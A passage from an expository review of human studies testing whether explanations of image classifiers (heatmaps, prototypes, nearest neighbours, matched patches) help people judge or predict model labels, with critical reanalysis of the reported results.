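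Even when the model did use the highlighted region, it may have used a different feature of it than a person would. A prototype's picture leaves the same uncertainty. A person may recognise a beagle from the outline of its ear while the network responds to the fur, and highlighting the ear does not show which feature the network used. This is a realistic possibility, because the networks that Brendel and Bethge tested kept most of their accuracy on pictures scrambled into textures.

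Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024), in *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, compared which pictures people and networks find difficult. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of photographs in ten object categories and tested 300 people on them. They then correlated people's accuracy on each picture with that of several networks, for ten explanation methods. The best combination, a VGG-16 with a version of SmoothGrad, reached a moderate rank correlation of 0.45. Some of that may be luck, since it is the highest of many correlations they tried.

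Alghetaa and colleagues treat the winning heatmaps as a working hypothesis about what people use. Testing it would require changing one property of a region at a time. For example, if a beagle's ear kept its outline but had another breed's fur, a person who relied on the outline would still answer "beagle", while a network that relied on the fur would not.

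## Can people pick the right class from competing explanations?

A viewer may recognise a dog in the highlighted parts of a photograph without knowing whether it is a beagle or a basset. A distinction test measures whether people can pick the right class when they see the explanations for several classes side by side. The main evidence comes from HIVE, a framework Kim and colleagues used to test Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with human participants.

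### Three tasks in HIVE

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, or 950 people in all. They tested all four methods on the CUB birds, and also tested Grad-CAM and BagNet on ImageNet. On average, the workers rated their machine learning experience between having heard about it and knowing the basics. Before starting, they read an everyday-language description of the method and saw explanations of one correct and one incorrect prediction.

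The framework has three tasks:

- In the agreement test, each worker judged one prediction for each of ten photographs, five of which the model had mislabelled. The four-point scale ran from confident that the prediction was wrong to confident that it was right.
- In the distinction test, workers see a photograph with four explanations in random order and choose the correct class.
- In output prediction, workers see the same four explanations but choose the class they think the model predicted. Only the Grad-CAM and BagNet studies included this task.

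Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a beagle "basset". In the agreement test, the right answer is to reject "basset". In the distinction test, it is to choose the explanation for "beagle", and in output prediction, the explanation for "basset". Output prediction therefore tests whether people can read the explanations, while the distinction test also requires them to notice when the model is wrong.

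According to the supplementary material for HIVE, when the Grad-CAM or BagNet model was right, workers saw explanations for its four highest-scoring classes. When it was wrong, they saw explanations for its three highest-scoring classes and the true class, so the right answer was always available.

### What hiding the names achieves

Kim and colleagues replaced the class names with generic labels such as "class 1" and "class 2". The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) points out that the workers then had to rely on the heatmaps, because nothing else distinguished the four options.

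With the class names hidden, only the explanations distinguish the four options. Without explanations, workers could only guess, so the baseline is 25%. A higher score shows that the explanations contain usable information about the class, but not that they would help someone who can also see the names, as most users of a classifier can.

Workers can still use some prior knowledge because they see the photograph. A person who recognises a castle may choose the heatmap that covers it best. This strategy is less useful on CUB, where every class is a bird species and a heatmap for the wrong species can cover the bird just as well.

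In another version of the ImageNet studies, Kim and colleagues told workers the true class of each photograph but still hid which explanation belonged to it. Accuracy on correct predictions was 49.2% with the class shown and 51.2% without it for Grad-CAM, and 34.8% and 38.4% for BagNet. They conclude that showing the class hurt performance, perhaps by drawing workers to heatmaps that fit the object's position. But with 50 people in each group, differences of two to four percentage points could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that knowing the true class didn't help.

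### Belief in right and wrong predictions

The next table gives the share of predictions that workers believed in the agreement test, in per cent.

| Method and dataset | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, CUB | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet, CUB | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, CUB | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
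| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

On the bird dataset CUB, workers believed 66% to 76% of the correct predictions and 54% to 67% of the incorrect ones. An explanation that helped people judge predictions would produce a large number in the last column, and none of the methods did. With BagNet, workers told correct predictions from incorrect ones fairly well on CUB but hardly at all on ImageNet. The reverse was true with Grad-CAM, so neither method has a consistent advantage.

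Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias. Their study can't show how much the explanations contributed, because no group saw predictions without them. Half of the predictions in the test were also wrong, although the four classifiers' accuracy on CUB ranges from 74.2% to 81.7%. A worker who expected a classifier to be right most of the time would have accepted many of the wrong labels regardless of the explanation.

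Kim and colleagues repeated the agreement test for Grad-CAM and BagNet with three example photographs of the predicted class beside each explanation. Overall accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points for Grad-CAM and 7.1 for BagNet. Most of the gain came from workers accepting more of the correct predictions. Averaged over the two datasets, they accepted about nine points more with either method, but rejected only 1.4 points more of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 4.6 with BagNet.

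ProtoTree's explanation is a sequence of decisions, so Kim and colleagues also let workers point to the first step they disagreed with. Overall accuracy in this version was 52.8%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Choosing among four explanations

In the distinction test, workers can compare competing explanations. The table shows how often, in per cent, they chose the correct class and how often they identified the model's prediction. The number after each ± is the standard deviation between workers.

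| Method and dataset | Correct class, model right | Correct class, model wrong | Model's class, model right | Model's class, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, CUB | 71.2 ± 33.3 | 26.4 ± 19.8 | 69.2 ± 32.3 | 53.6 ± 27.0 |
| BagNet, CUB | 45.6 ± 28.0 | 32.0 ± 20.8 | 50.4 ± 32.8 | 30.0 ± 24.1 |
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 54.5 ± 30.3 | – | – | – |
| ProtoTree, CUB | 33.8 ± 15.9 | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2 ± 24.7 | 30.0 ± 22.4 | 48.0 ± 28.3 | 35.6 ± 24.1 |
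| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4 ± 28.0 | 26.0 ± 18.4 | 46.8 ± 29.0 | 34.0 ± 24.1 |

Workers beat the 25% baseline with every method when the model was right, but did little or no better than guessing when it was wrong.

The large standard deviations describe how much individual workers differed, and they overstate the uncertainty in the averages. For Grad-CAM on CUB, the true average probably lies between about 62% and 81%. Some of the variation between workers is luck, because each worker saw only five photographs of each kind and could only score multiples of 20%. If every worker had a 71.2% chance of choosing correctly on each photograph, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 20 points. The observed 33.3 is much larger, so some workers were better at the task than others, or some sets of photographs were easier. For the photographs that the model had mislabelled, the observed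 19.8 is almost exactly what pure guessing would produce.

Kim and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls on photographs the model mislabels because explanations of correct predictions are more coherent and convincing. A simpler explanation may be that workers choose the class the model seems to favour. A worker who always did this, and read the heatmaps perfectly, would score 100% when the model was right and 0% when it was wrong. The Grad-CAM results on CUB partly fit this pattern. On mislabelled photographs, workers identified the model's class 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they found the correct one. They could read the heatmaps to some extent, but this didn't show them the model's mistake.

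On CUB, people picked the right class 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 45.6% with BagNet, a gap too large to be chance. BagNet's explanations were harder to tell apart even though its heatmap is faithful by construction and Grad-CAM's is a post-hoc estimate. Some of the gap may come from the classifiers, because the two methods explained different ones.

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are harder to compare with the others. ProtoPNet's explanations are so long that each worker saw only four photographs, all of which the model had labelled correctly. The study still took twice as long as those for Grad-CAM and BagNet. ProtoTree's workers reached one of four classes through two yes-or-no decisions. If both decisions were equally hard, an overall accuracy of 33.8% means that workers got each decision right about 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

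Kim and colleagues also checked whether an automatic measure could replace the workers. They found that how well Grad-CAM's heatmaps covered the object had almost no correlation with workers' confidence in the agreement test, and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction test. On correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, the heatmaps for the predicted class and for the class with the second-highest score both had an average intersection-over-union of 0.60 with the box around the object. Heatmaps for "beagle" and "basset" can both cover the same dog, so a high overlap doesn't show which class is right.

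### BagNet and the missing totals

BagNet's output prediction results are the most surprising, because workers could see the answer in the heatmaps without knowing anything about birds. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so workers only had to pick the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. Kim and colleagues had put the four heatmaps on a common colour scale to preserve the differences in strength. Yet workers picked the right heatmap only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The second figure is not significantly better than guessing.

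Kim and colleagues conclude that BagNet's heatmaps for the leading classes look similar to people. A likely reason is that viewers would have to add up colours across the whole picture. In the invented image with four patches, the beagle logits were 12, 6, 2 and 0, which average 5. If the basset logits for the same patches were 6, 5, 5 and 5, they would average 5.25 and the model would predict "basset". On a common scale, many people would choose the beagle heatmap because it would contain by far the darkest patch, even though the basset heatmap's moderate colour everywhere would give a higher average.

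The darkest patch is a particularly poor guide to BagNet's label, which depends mostly on how many patches support a class. Even people who estimate the whole coloured area instead can easily miss a difference of 5%.

This kind of display gives the viewer only a rough impression of the exact contributions. The colours show where the evidence is, but the label depends on the total amount. Printing the totals, 5.00 and 5.25, below the two heatmaps would make output prediction trivial and show that the decision was close, which is hard to see from the colours alone. The totals would help less with the distinction test because they would not show whether "basset" was correct.

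In the agreement test, the colours couldn't show the total even approximately, because workers saw only one heatmap for each photograph and Kim and colleagues scaled each heatmap separately. A class with weak evidence could look as vivid as one with strong evidence.

Workers did not seem to notice how badly they were reading the heatmaps. After the BagNet distinction test on CUB, they rated their understanding of the method at 4.0 on average, where 4 means "good". The rating fell only to 3.9 after they learned their scores. One participant in the HIVE studies did write that they had felt able to judge the amount of positive and negative evidence but had apparently been wrong.

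### The human test of Sum-of-Parts

You et al. used the distinction test to check whether Sum-of-Parts explanations differ enough between classes to be useful. They selected 100 photographs from ImageNet-S, each from a different class, and had three online workers judge each photograph for every explanation method. Workers saw the original photograph and four copies, one for each of four classes. In each copy, a black outline marked the area selected by the explanation for that class, and hatching covered the rest.

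The results appear only as a bar chart. Sum-of-Parts was among the methods with the highest accuracy, but most methods scored similarly and the error bars were wide. You et al. conclude that no method was clearly best and that the groups for different classes are distinctive enough to provide meaningful explanations. The comparison used the heatmap methods in their original form because the converted classifiers explain only the class they predict.

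The test was too small to detect moderate differences. Each method had 300 answers, three for each of 100 photographs. Even if the answers were all independent, two methods with accuracies near 50% would have to differ by about eight percentage points for the difference to be significant. Answers about the same photograph are probably not independent, so the real threshold is higher.

Two comparisons that You et al. make with HIVE do not hold up well. They describe their sample as larger than HIVE's, but each Grad-CAM or BagNet study in HIVE used ten sets of ten photographs and five workers per set, which gives 500 answers. They also describe their wide error bars as consistent with HIVE, but the large numbers after the ± signs in HIVE describe differences between workers. You et al. got their error bars by repeatedly resampling the data, which normally estimates the uncertainty of an average.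 HIVE's averages were certain enough to separate Grad-CAM from BagNet on CUB.

It is also unclear which question the workers answered. According to the paper's text, they guessed the model's prediction, but the interface showed the question "Which class do you think is correct?" The two questions have the same answer only when the model is right, and Sum-of-Parts mislabels about 27% of ImageNet-S photographs. If the test included such photographs and answers were scored against the model's prediction, a worker who chose the correct class for one of them would have been marked wrong. In HIVE, the choice of question changed the Grad-CAM score on mislabelled birds from 26.4% to 53.6%.

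The test also does not show whether the parts are enough for a person, because workers could always see the original photograph. A worker could succeed by recognising the beagle in the photograph and choosing the copy whose outline followed the dog most closely, even if nobody could name a beagle from the outlined patches alone. Testing the patches would require a recognition test without the original photograph.

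The instructions mention only the outlined areas, not scores or weights. Yet the explanations for two breeds may differ mainly in these numbers, and the few nonzero contributions would be easy to print. Comparing workers who saw the numbers with workers who saw only the outlines would show how much the numbers help. Workers had little time for close study in any case, since five cents per photograph at $7.50 an hour implies about 24 seconds for each.

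### Objections to HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, since one person may call "somewhat similar" what another calls "somewhat not similar". This weakens the comparison between people's similarity ratings and the models' scores. The problem matters less for the share of predictions that workers believed, which depends only on whether they leaned towards "correct" or "incorrect". In the distinction test, workers who saw Grad-CAM or BagNet explanations gave no ratings.

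The workers' similarity ratings were also consistent with their choices. In the ProtoPNet distinction test, they gave the prototypes of the class they chose an average similarity of 2.9 out of 4, compared with 2.1 for the classes they rejected. They seem to have understood that the model picks the class whose prototypes look most like the photograph, even though they judged similarity differently from how the model computes it.

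Davoodi and colleagues also criticise HIVE for hiding the activation values. To avoid influencing the ratings, Kim and colleagues had removed ProtoPNet's similarity scores, weights, heatmaps and class totals, and shuffled the prototypes. Workers therefore couldn't tell which matches contributed most to the sum. This objection applies directly to ProtoPNet's 54.5% in the distinction test. Workers did far better in Davoodi and colleagues' own test, which showed relative strengths, but the class numbers in that test could reveal the answer.

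The 54.5% is in one respect the more interesting result, because workers had only pictures and still did more than twice as well as guessing. But the explanations included the whole photographs the prototypes came from, so workers may have compared entire birds and ignored the matched regions. If they did, we can learn little about the parts from their success.

Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class, while the model compares an image with all its prototypes. They call this the opposite of how many such methods work. That seems too strong for ProtoPNet, whose logit for a class is a sum that depends mainly on that class's own prototypes, so a display with one list per class follows the structure of the sum. But the sorting leaves out nearly all of the 200 species, and it would suit ProtoPool badly because that method shares prototypes between classes.

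Davoodi and colleagues also doubt that people unfamiliar with 200 kinds of bird can use class labels to judge prototypes. Kim and colleagues chose birds because of this unfamiliarity, but it means that a worker who picks the wrong species may have received a poor explanation or may not know which differences between birds matter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is far from real use and propose studies with bird experts.

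The remaining objections concern the number of prototype methods, the use of a single dataset for them, and the misleading rectangles around matched regions. The criticisms about prototypes don't affect the Grad-CAM or BagNet results, so the finding that people can't reliably pick out BagNet's strongest heatmap stands. Davoodi and colleagues accept HIVE's agreement and distinction tests for ProtoTree because the tests follow the tree, and they write that HIVE found the tree structure interpretable. The evidence for that is workers' success with a simple tree for classifying fruit, but they did only slightly better than chance with ProtoTree's own decisions.

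### Competing explanations in later studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have used similar tasks, often with easier choices. *EPIC* (2025) explains already trained classifiers through prototypes. In one of its tests, people saw a photograph with explanations for the model's two strongest classes and had to identify which class the model had selected. They did significantly better than chance on both ImageNet and CUB. This is output prediction with two options instead of four, so chance is 50%. The result shows that people can read the explanations to some degree, but not that they can find the correct class when the model is wrong. *EPIC* tests that separately by measuring how often people accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones.

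In *ProDG* (2026), people chose which of two explanations better matched a photograph, one using the model's most strongly activated classes and the other using random classes. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet and less well on CUB. Random alternatives make the ImageNet task fairly easy, because the alternative to a beagle is more often something like a castle than another dog, such as a basset. On CUB, even a random alternative is another bird, which may explain the lower accuracy.

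*DisParQ* (2026) cites HIVE as its inspiration but tests only one part of the explanation. Its 120 participants saw a visualised concept and chose which of four regions in a new image the model had matched to it, or "None of the above". They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 52% with CFM, compared with at most 25% for guessing. People can therefore often predict the model's match when they have several regions to compare, even though the ratings in HIVE showed little relation to the models' scores. Participants did not have to choose between classes, so someone could find every matching region on a beagle and still not know why the model preferred "beagle" to "basset".

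*Tell me why* (2025) examines whether people think the image regions that activate a prototype belong together, which doesn't require a choice between classes. It considers HIVE inapplicable here because participants don't see the explanation as a reason for a particular label. For clinical use, however, it calls for protocols like HIVE, combined with measures that reflect how clinicians work.

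## Why explanations convince viewers, and how they change decisions

In HIVE's agreement test, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation came with them. The test did not show how a viewer gets from a highlighted region to a belief. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose an answer for heatmaps in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. In their theory, a viewer imagines which regions they would mark for each possible label, then infers that the model chose the label whose imagined regions best match the heatmap.

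### Comparing a heatmap with an imagined one

Before seeing a heatmap, the viewer expects the model to decide as they would. Let *P*(*c* | *x*) be the probability they give to the model having chosen label *c* for photograph *x*. When they see the heatmap *e*, they update this probability by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c*′, *x*) *P*(*c*′ | *x*)

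The sum runs over all the labels the viewer is considering. The term *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) measures how readily the viewer would have drawn this heatmap to explain *c*:

*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = *λ* exp[−*λ*(1 − *s*)]

Here *s* is the similarity between the displayed heatmap and the one the viewer would draw for *c*. It is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they have the same pattern. The number *λ* sets how quickly support for a label falls as *s* falls. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people's tendency to generalize from one thing to another declines roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

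With only two labels, the formula reduces to an addition:

log odds after = log odds before + *λ*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "car" because of the road, and a viewer has to decide whether it answered "car" or "street". At first the viewer gives "car" a probability of 90%. The heatmap covers the road, so it has a similarity of 0.2 to the region the viewer would mark for "car" and 0.8 to the region they would mark for "street". If *λ* is 5, the heatmap multiplies the odds of "street" by about 20, which raises its probability from 10% to 69%. The viewer now wrongly believes the classifier probably answered "street", even though the heatmap is faithful.

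A heatmap on the car would make the viewer more confident in the label "car", even if the model had used a reflection in the paint. Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a heatmap that covers the dog doesn't help someone choose between "beagle" and "basset" if they would mark the same dog for both.

### How well the theory predicts people's answers

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which a ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants guessed which of two labels the model had given. One was the true label, and the other was the model's wrong answer or, if the model was right, a class it often confuses with the true one. Forty-one people saw no heatmap, and their answers served as the starting probabilities. Another 46 saw a heatmap made, much as in RISE, from the model's scores for randomly masked pictures.

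In a separate drawing experiment, 65 people marked regions for the true label and 72 marked regions for the other label. The average drawings served as proxies for the heatmaps that viewers imagine.

The table shows how often participants correctly identified the model's label, calculated from the paper's regression.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without heatmap | 86% | 33% |
| With heatmap | 83% | 47% |

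Without a heatmap, people mostly assumed that the model had given the true label. Heatmaps partly corrected this, but people still identified the model's mistakes less than half the time. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the heatmap made people's answers less accurate.

Across the photographs, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often people identified the model's label. Much of this agreement probably comes from the starting probabilities, which separate the photographs the model got right from those it got wrong. However, a version of the formula that ignored the heatmap predicted the answers significantly worse, so the comparison with the drawings also improves the predictions.

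In the drawing experiment, one group was asked to enclose the named object and the other to enclose the regions they thought "the robot" had attended to. Some of the difference between the two sets of drawings may therefore come from the wording of the instructions.

### Convincing without informing

A heatmap can convince viewers who compare it with their own expectations, even if it contains no information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some heatmap methods depend neither on the trained model nor on how the training data were generated. The paper compares these methods to edge detection, which needs no model. According to the formula, an outline of a car would still strengthen a viewer's belief that the model had answered "car".

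Viewers may not notice when an explanation has taught them nothing. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a test in which 50 online workers used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were highly confident in similar shares of their correct and incorrect answers.

### Explanations chosen to persuade

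A system can also learn which explanations win a particular person over. Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) built one called Ardent, which they describe in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*. It works as follows:

1. A person sees a picture and gives a label.
2. Ardent shows them the model's label.
3. It shows an explanation of the model's label, then others for as long as the person wants to see more.
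4. The person gives a final label.
5. Ardent updates its estimate of which explanations influence this person.

It assumes that each explanation *e* changes the person's belief in a label *a* by multiplication:

new belief in *a* ∝ old belief in *a* × *q*(*e*, *x*, *a*)

The number *q* measures how likely the person thinks this explanation would be if *a* were correct. The rule has the same form as Yang and colleagues' formula, but here the person is judging which label is true, not which one the model gave. Ardent can't observe *q*, so it estimates it from the person's final labels. It then shows the explanation with the highest estimated *q* for the model's label first. Its objective is to have the person adopt that label as often as possible, whether or not the label is right.

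Chan and colleagues tested Ardent with 32 people on 70 CIFAR-10 pictures, chosen to be hard for both people and networks. The five types of explanation were two heatmap methods, two methods that show training examples, and one that looks for the smallest mask that changes the model's label.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.0% |
| People alone | 72.5% |
| People with their favourite type of explanation | 75.7% |
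| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People with Ardent | 83.4% |

No group saw the model's label without an explanation, so some of the gain over people alone may come from the label. But the other two explanation groups also saw the label, and Ardent's lead over them suggests that the choice of explanation matters. With 32 people in three groups, the size of that lead is uncertain.

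The model was wrong on half of the pictures, so people who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. To reach 83.4%, Ardent's users must have correctly labelled at least two thirds of the pictures it got wrong. These overall accuracies don't show whether Ardent also led people to abandon correct answers more often than a random order did.

Chan and colleagues expect that explanations of a wrong label will look nonsensical and so warn the person. Ardent's ranking weakens this safeguard by placing such explanations late in the order, because they have a low *q* for the model's label. Chan and colleagues' simulations can't reveal this problem. In the main one, the only persuasive explanation supports a treatment that is always correct for the patients concerned.

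They recognise the general danger, citing earlier work in which people accepted more suggestions from an overconfident model, and they question the ethics of creating such overconfidence on purpose. They also point out that Ardent assumes either the person or the model is right.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a model's labels in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw one of four explanations:

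- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that most raises the class score
- a map from an object detector that highlights the most prominent object and ignores the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly, called nearest neighbours

The photographs came from ImageNet or from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 dog breeds. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images that the network also mislabelled. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

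| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the object detector. Grad-CAM was hardly better than the object detector, whose map contains no information about the classifier. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours showed that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern the bird lacked. A heatmap, by contrast, often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

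On dog images, nearest neighbours and extremal perturbation made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone. The neighbours did harm because of the adversarial images, whose wrong labels were often breeds that look much like the dog in the photograph, so the neighbours seemed to confirm the mistake. When Nguyen and colleagues considered only unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the dataset, people shown neighbours had the best result, judging 82.9% of the dog labels correctly. A rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps scored lower than the rule.

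Experts also did better with neighbours. In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, those who saw neighbours judged 76.7% of the labels correctly, compared with 68.0% for those who saw Grad-CAM.

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* reaches a similar conclusion about heatmaps. Other types of explanation usually outperformed them, and so did plain confidence scores in most comparisons.

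### A few matched patches

Nearest neighbours show that two photographs are alike but not which parts the model compared. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) introduces CHM-Corr, a classifier that also shows the matching parts. It first finds the 50 training images most similar to the whole photograph. It then divides the photograph into 49 patches and finds the best match for each patch in each of these 50 images. An image's score is the sum of its five highest patch similarities, counting only patches that matter for the comparison. CHM-Corr reranks the 50 images by this score and predicts the most common class among the top 20.

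The explanation shows up to five of those images from the predicted class and marks the five matched patches in each. A second classifier, EMD-Corr, selects the five pairs differently. Both classifiers use much shorter sums than ProtoPNet does.

About 60 people judged each method's labels on the CUB birds, and half of the labels were wrong. All figures in the next table are percentages. The last column is a calculation of how accurate people would be if they accepted labels as readily as in the experiment but only 15% of the labels were wrong, which is closer to these classifiers' real error rate.

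| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct decisions, half of labels wrong | Correct decisions, 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 41.2 | 65.5 | 82.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3 | 33.2 | 64.8 | 86.8 |
| EMD-Corr | 84.9 | 50.3 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| CHM-Corr | 86.0 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 81.1 |

(The values 96.3 and 50.3 follow from the overall accuracies and rejection rates in the paper.)

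Nearest neighbours were the most convincing explanation, leading people to accept more right labels and more wrong ones. Matched patches made people more sceptical of both. But CHM-Corr users were also better at telling right labels from wrong ones. They accepted right labels 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 31 points for people without an explanation.

The best explanation depends on the measure. CHM-Corr was best at exposing errors and had the highest accuracy when half of the labels were wrong. With 15% wrong, CHM-Corr's users would lose more accuracy by rejecting right labels than they would gain by catching extra errors, so they would do slightly worse than people without an explanation. They would do better than those people only if more than about 24% of the labels were wrong. Someone who accepted every label without looking would score 85% in the last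 column, and only people with nearest neighbours would score higher.

Each classifier explained its own predictions, so the groups also saw different photographs. In a second comparison that avoids this problem, Nguyen and colleagues showed other people the same training images without the patch markings. For CHM-Corr, people's accuracy on CUB was 65.7% without the markings and 69.7% with them. For EMD-Corr, it was 64.1% without them and 67.6% with them. Both differences were statistically significant, which is good evidence that seeing the parts can improve people's judgment.

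On ImageNet, the markings made no significant difference. People without any explanation scored 81.6%, the highest of any group, perhaps because they already knew most of the objects. Neighbours had helped people on ImageNet in the 2021 experiment, but in that experiment all groups judged the labels of the same network.

The original CHM-Corr sometimes used patches that a birdwatcher would not choose, such as background. It still labelled 83.3% of the birds correctly, while a version that compared five body parts, such as the beak and tail, reached about 81.5%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the odd patches made viewers doubt the label. This would fit Yang and colleagues' theory, in which unexpected evidence weakens belief. Such doubt helps viewers reject wrong labels but can also make them reject correct ones.

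### Learning to predict the model

In all these tests of acceptance, people saw the model's label, so they could do well by recognising the bird themselves, without knowing how the model decided. A test of prediction hides the label. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), found that heatmaps helped people notice some features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers on new images.

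*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) examined when heatmaps do help people, with 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, people studied five images with the model's label and a heatmap, then predicted the model's label for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, so people had to apply a rule they had learned. The study measured utility, which is these people's accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so a value above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

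In the first of three tasks, a network separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The control was a map of visually striking regions, computed without the network.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
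| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's labels for huskies and wolves in the last session, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. Some methods gave a smaller but significant benefit on leaves, but none gave a significant benefit on foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Location was enough for the huskies, because a heatmap that highlights the snow shows that the model ignores the animal. For the foxes, the highlighted regions of the two classes look alike, and a viewer who sees an ear highlighted can't tell which ear shape counts. Utility was strongly related to a computed measure of how similar the two classes' highlighted regions looked, but not to scores on the deletion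 test. The least useful methods on the first two tasks were among the most faithful by that test.

Faithfulness may still matter to understanding, since the heatmap methods also differed in how they looked. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated its effect in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They used artificial curves instead of photographs so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A peak or a valley in one short stretch of each curve determined its class, and random movements elsewhere looked much the same. The researchers set this rule themselves, so no trained model was involved. A heatmap marked the stretch, either exactly or shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was correct.

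Each of 200 participants completed 20 practice trials with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more curves, with the heatmap still visible.

| Heatmap correct | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The drop between 100% and 85% was not statistically significant, but the drop between 85% and 70% was. Below that, hardly anyone learned the rule, so worse heatmaps had little further effect. Small differences in faithfulness may therefore not matter to viewers, while larger ones do.

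Even exact heatmaps helped only some participants. Those who saw them mostly scored either close to guessing or high, and most could not name the rule afterwards. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern. The heatmap again showed only where to look, and participants had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Baer and colleagues also found that participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so people with flawed heatmaps could not tell from their own impression how little they had understood.

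### Helping viewers decide when to believe

Most of the experiments on photographs used networks designed in 2014 or 2015. Newer work has begun to test the written explanations that vision-language models give for their answers. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) adds scores for explanation quality. Visual Fidelity measures how well the text fits the picture, and Contrastiveness measures how well it supports the answer over plausible alternatives.

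On A-OKVQA, a collection of questions about pictures, showing people the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1% compared with showing the explanation alone. It also reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) by 15.4% and under-reliance (rejecting right ones) by 5.3%. Matched patches had reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Either score alone reduced over-reliance by only about 2% to 4%, which suggests that viewers need to know both whether an explanation is true of the picture and whether it supports this answer over others. Random scores did not produce the same gains, so the improvement did not come just from seeing a number.

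Better examples can also help people reject wrong predictions without making them doubt correct ones. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compares ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours selected by the features that matter for the class. Non-experts rated how correct each prediction seemed, with higher ratings meaning more correct. For wrong predictions, the average rating was 2.83 with ordinary neighbours and 2.49 with the selected ones. For correct predictions, the averages were almost the same, at 4.35 and 4.33.
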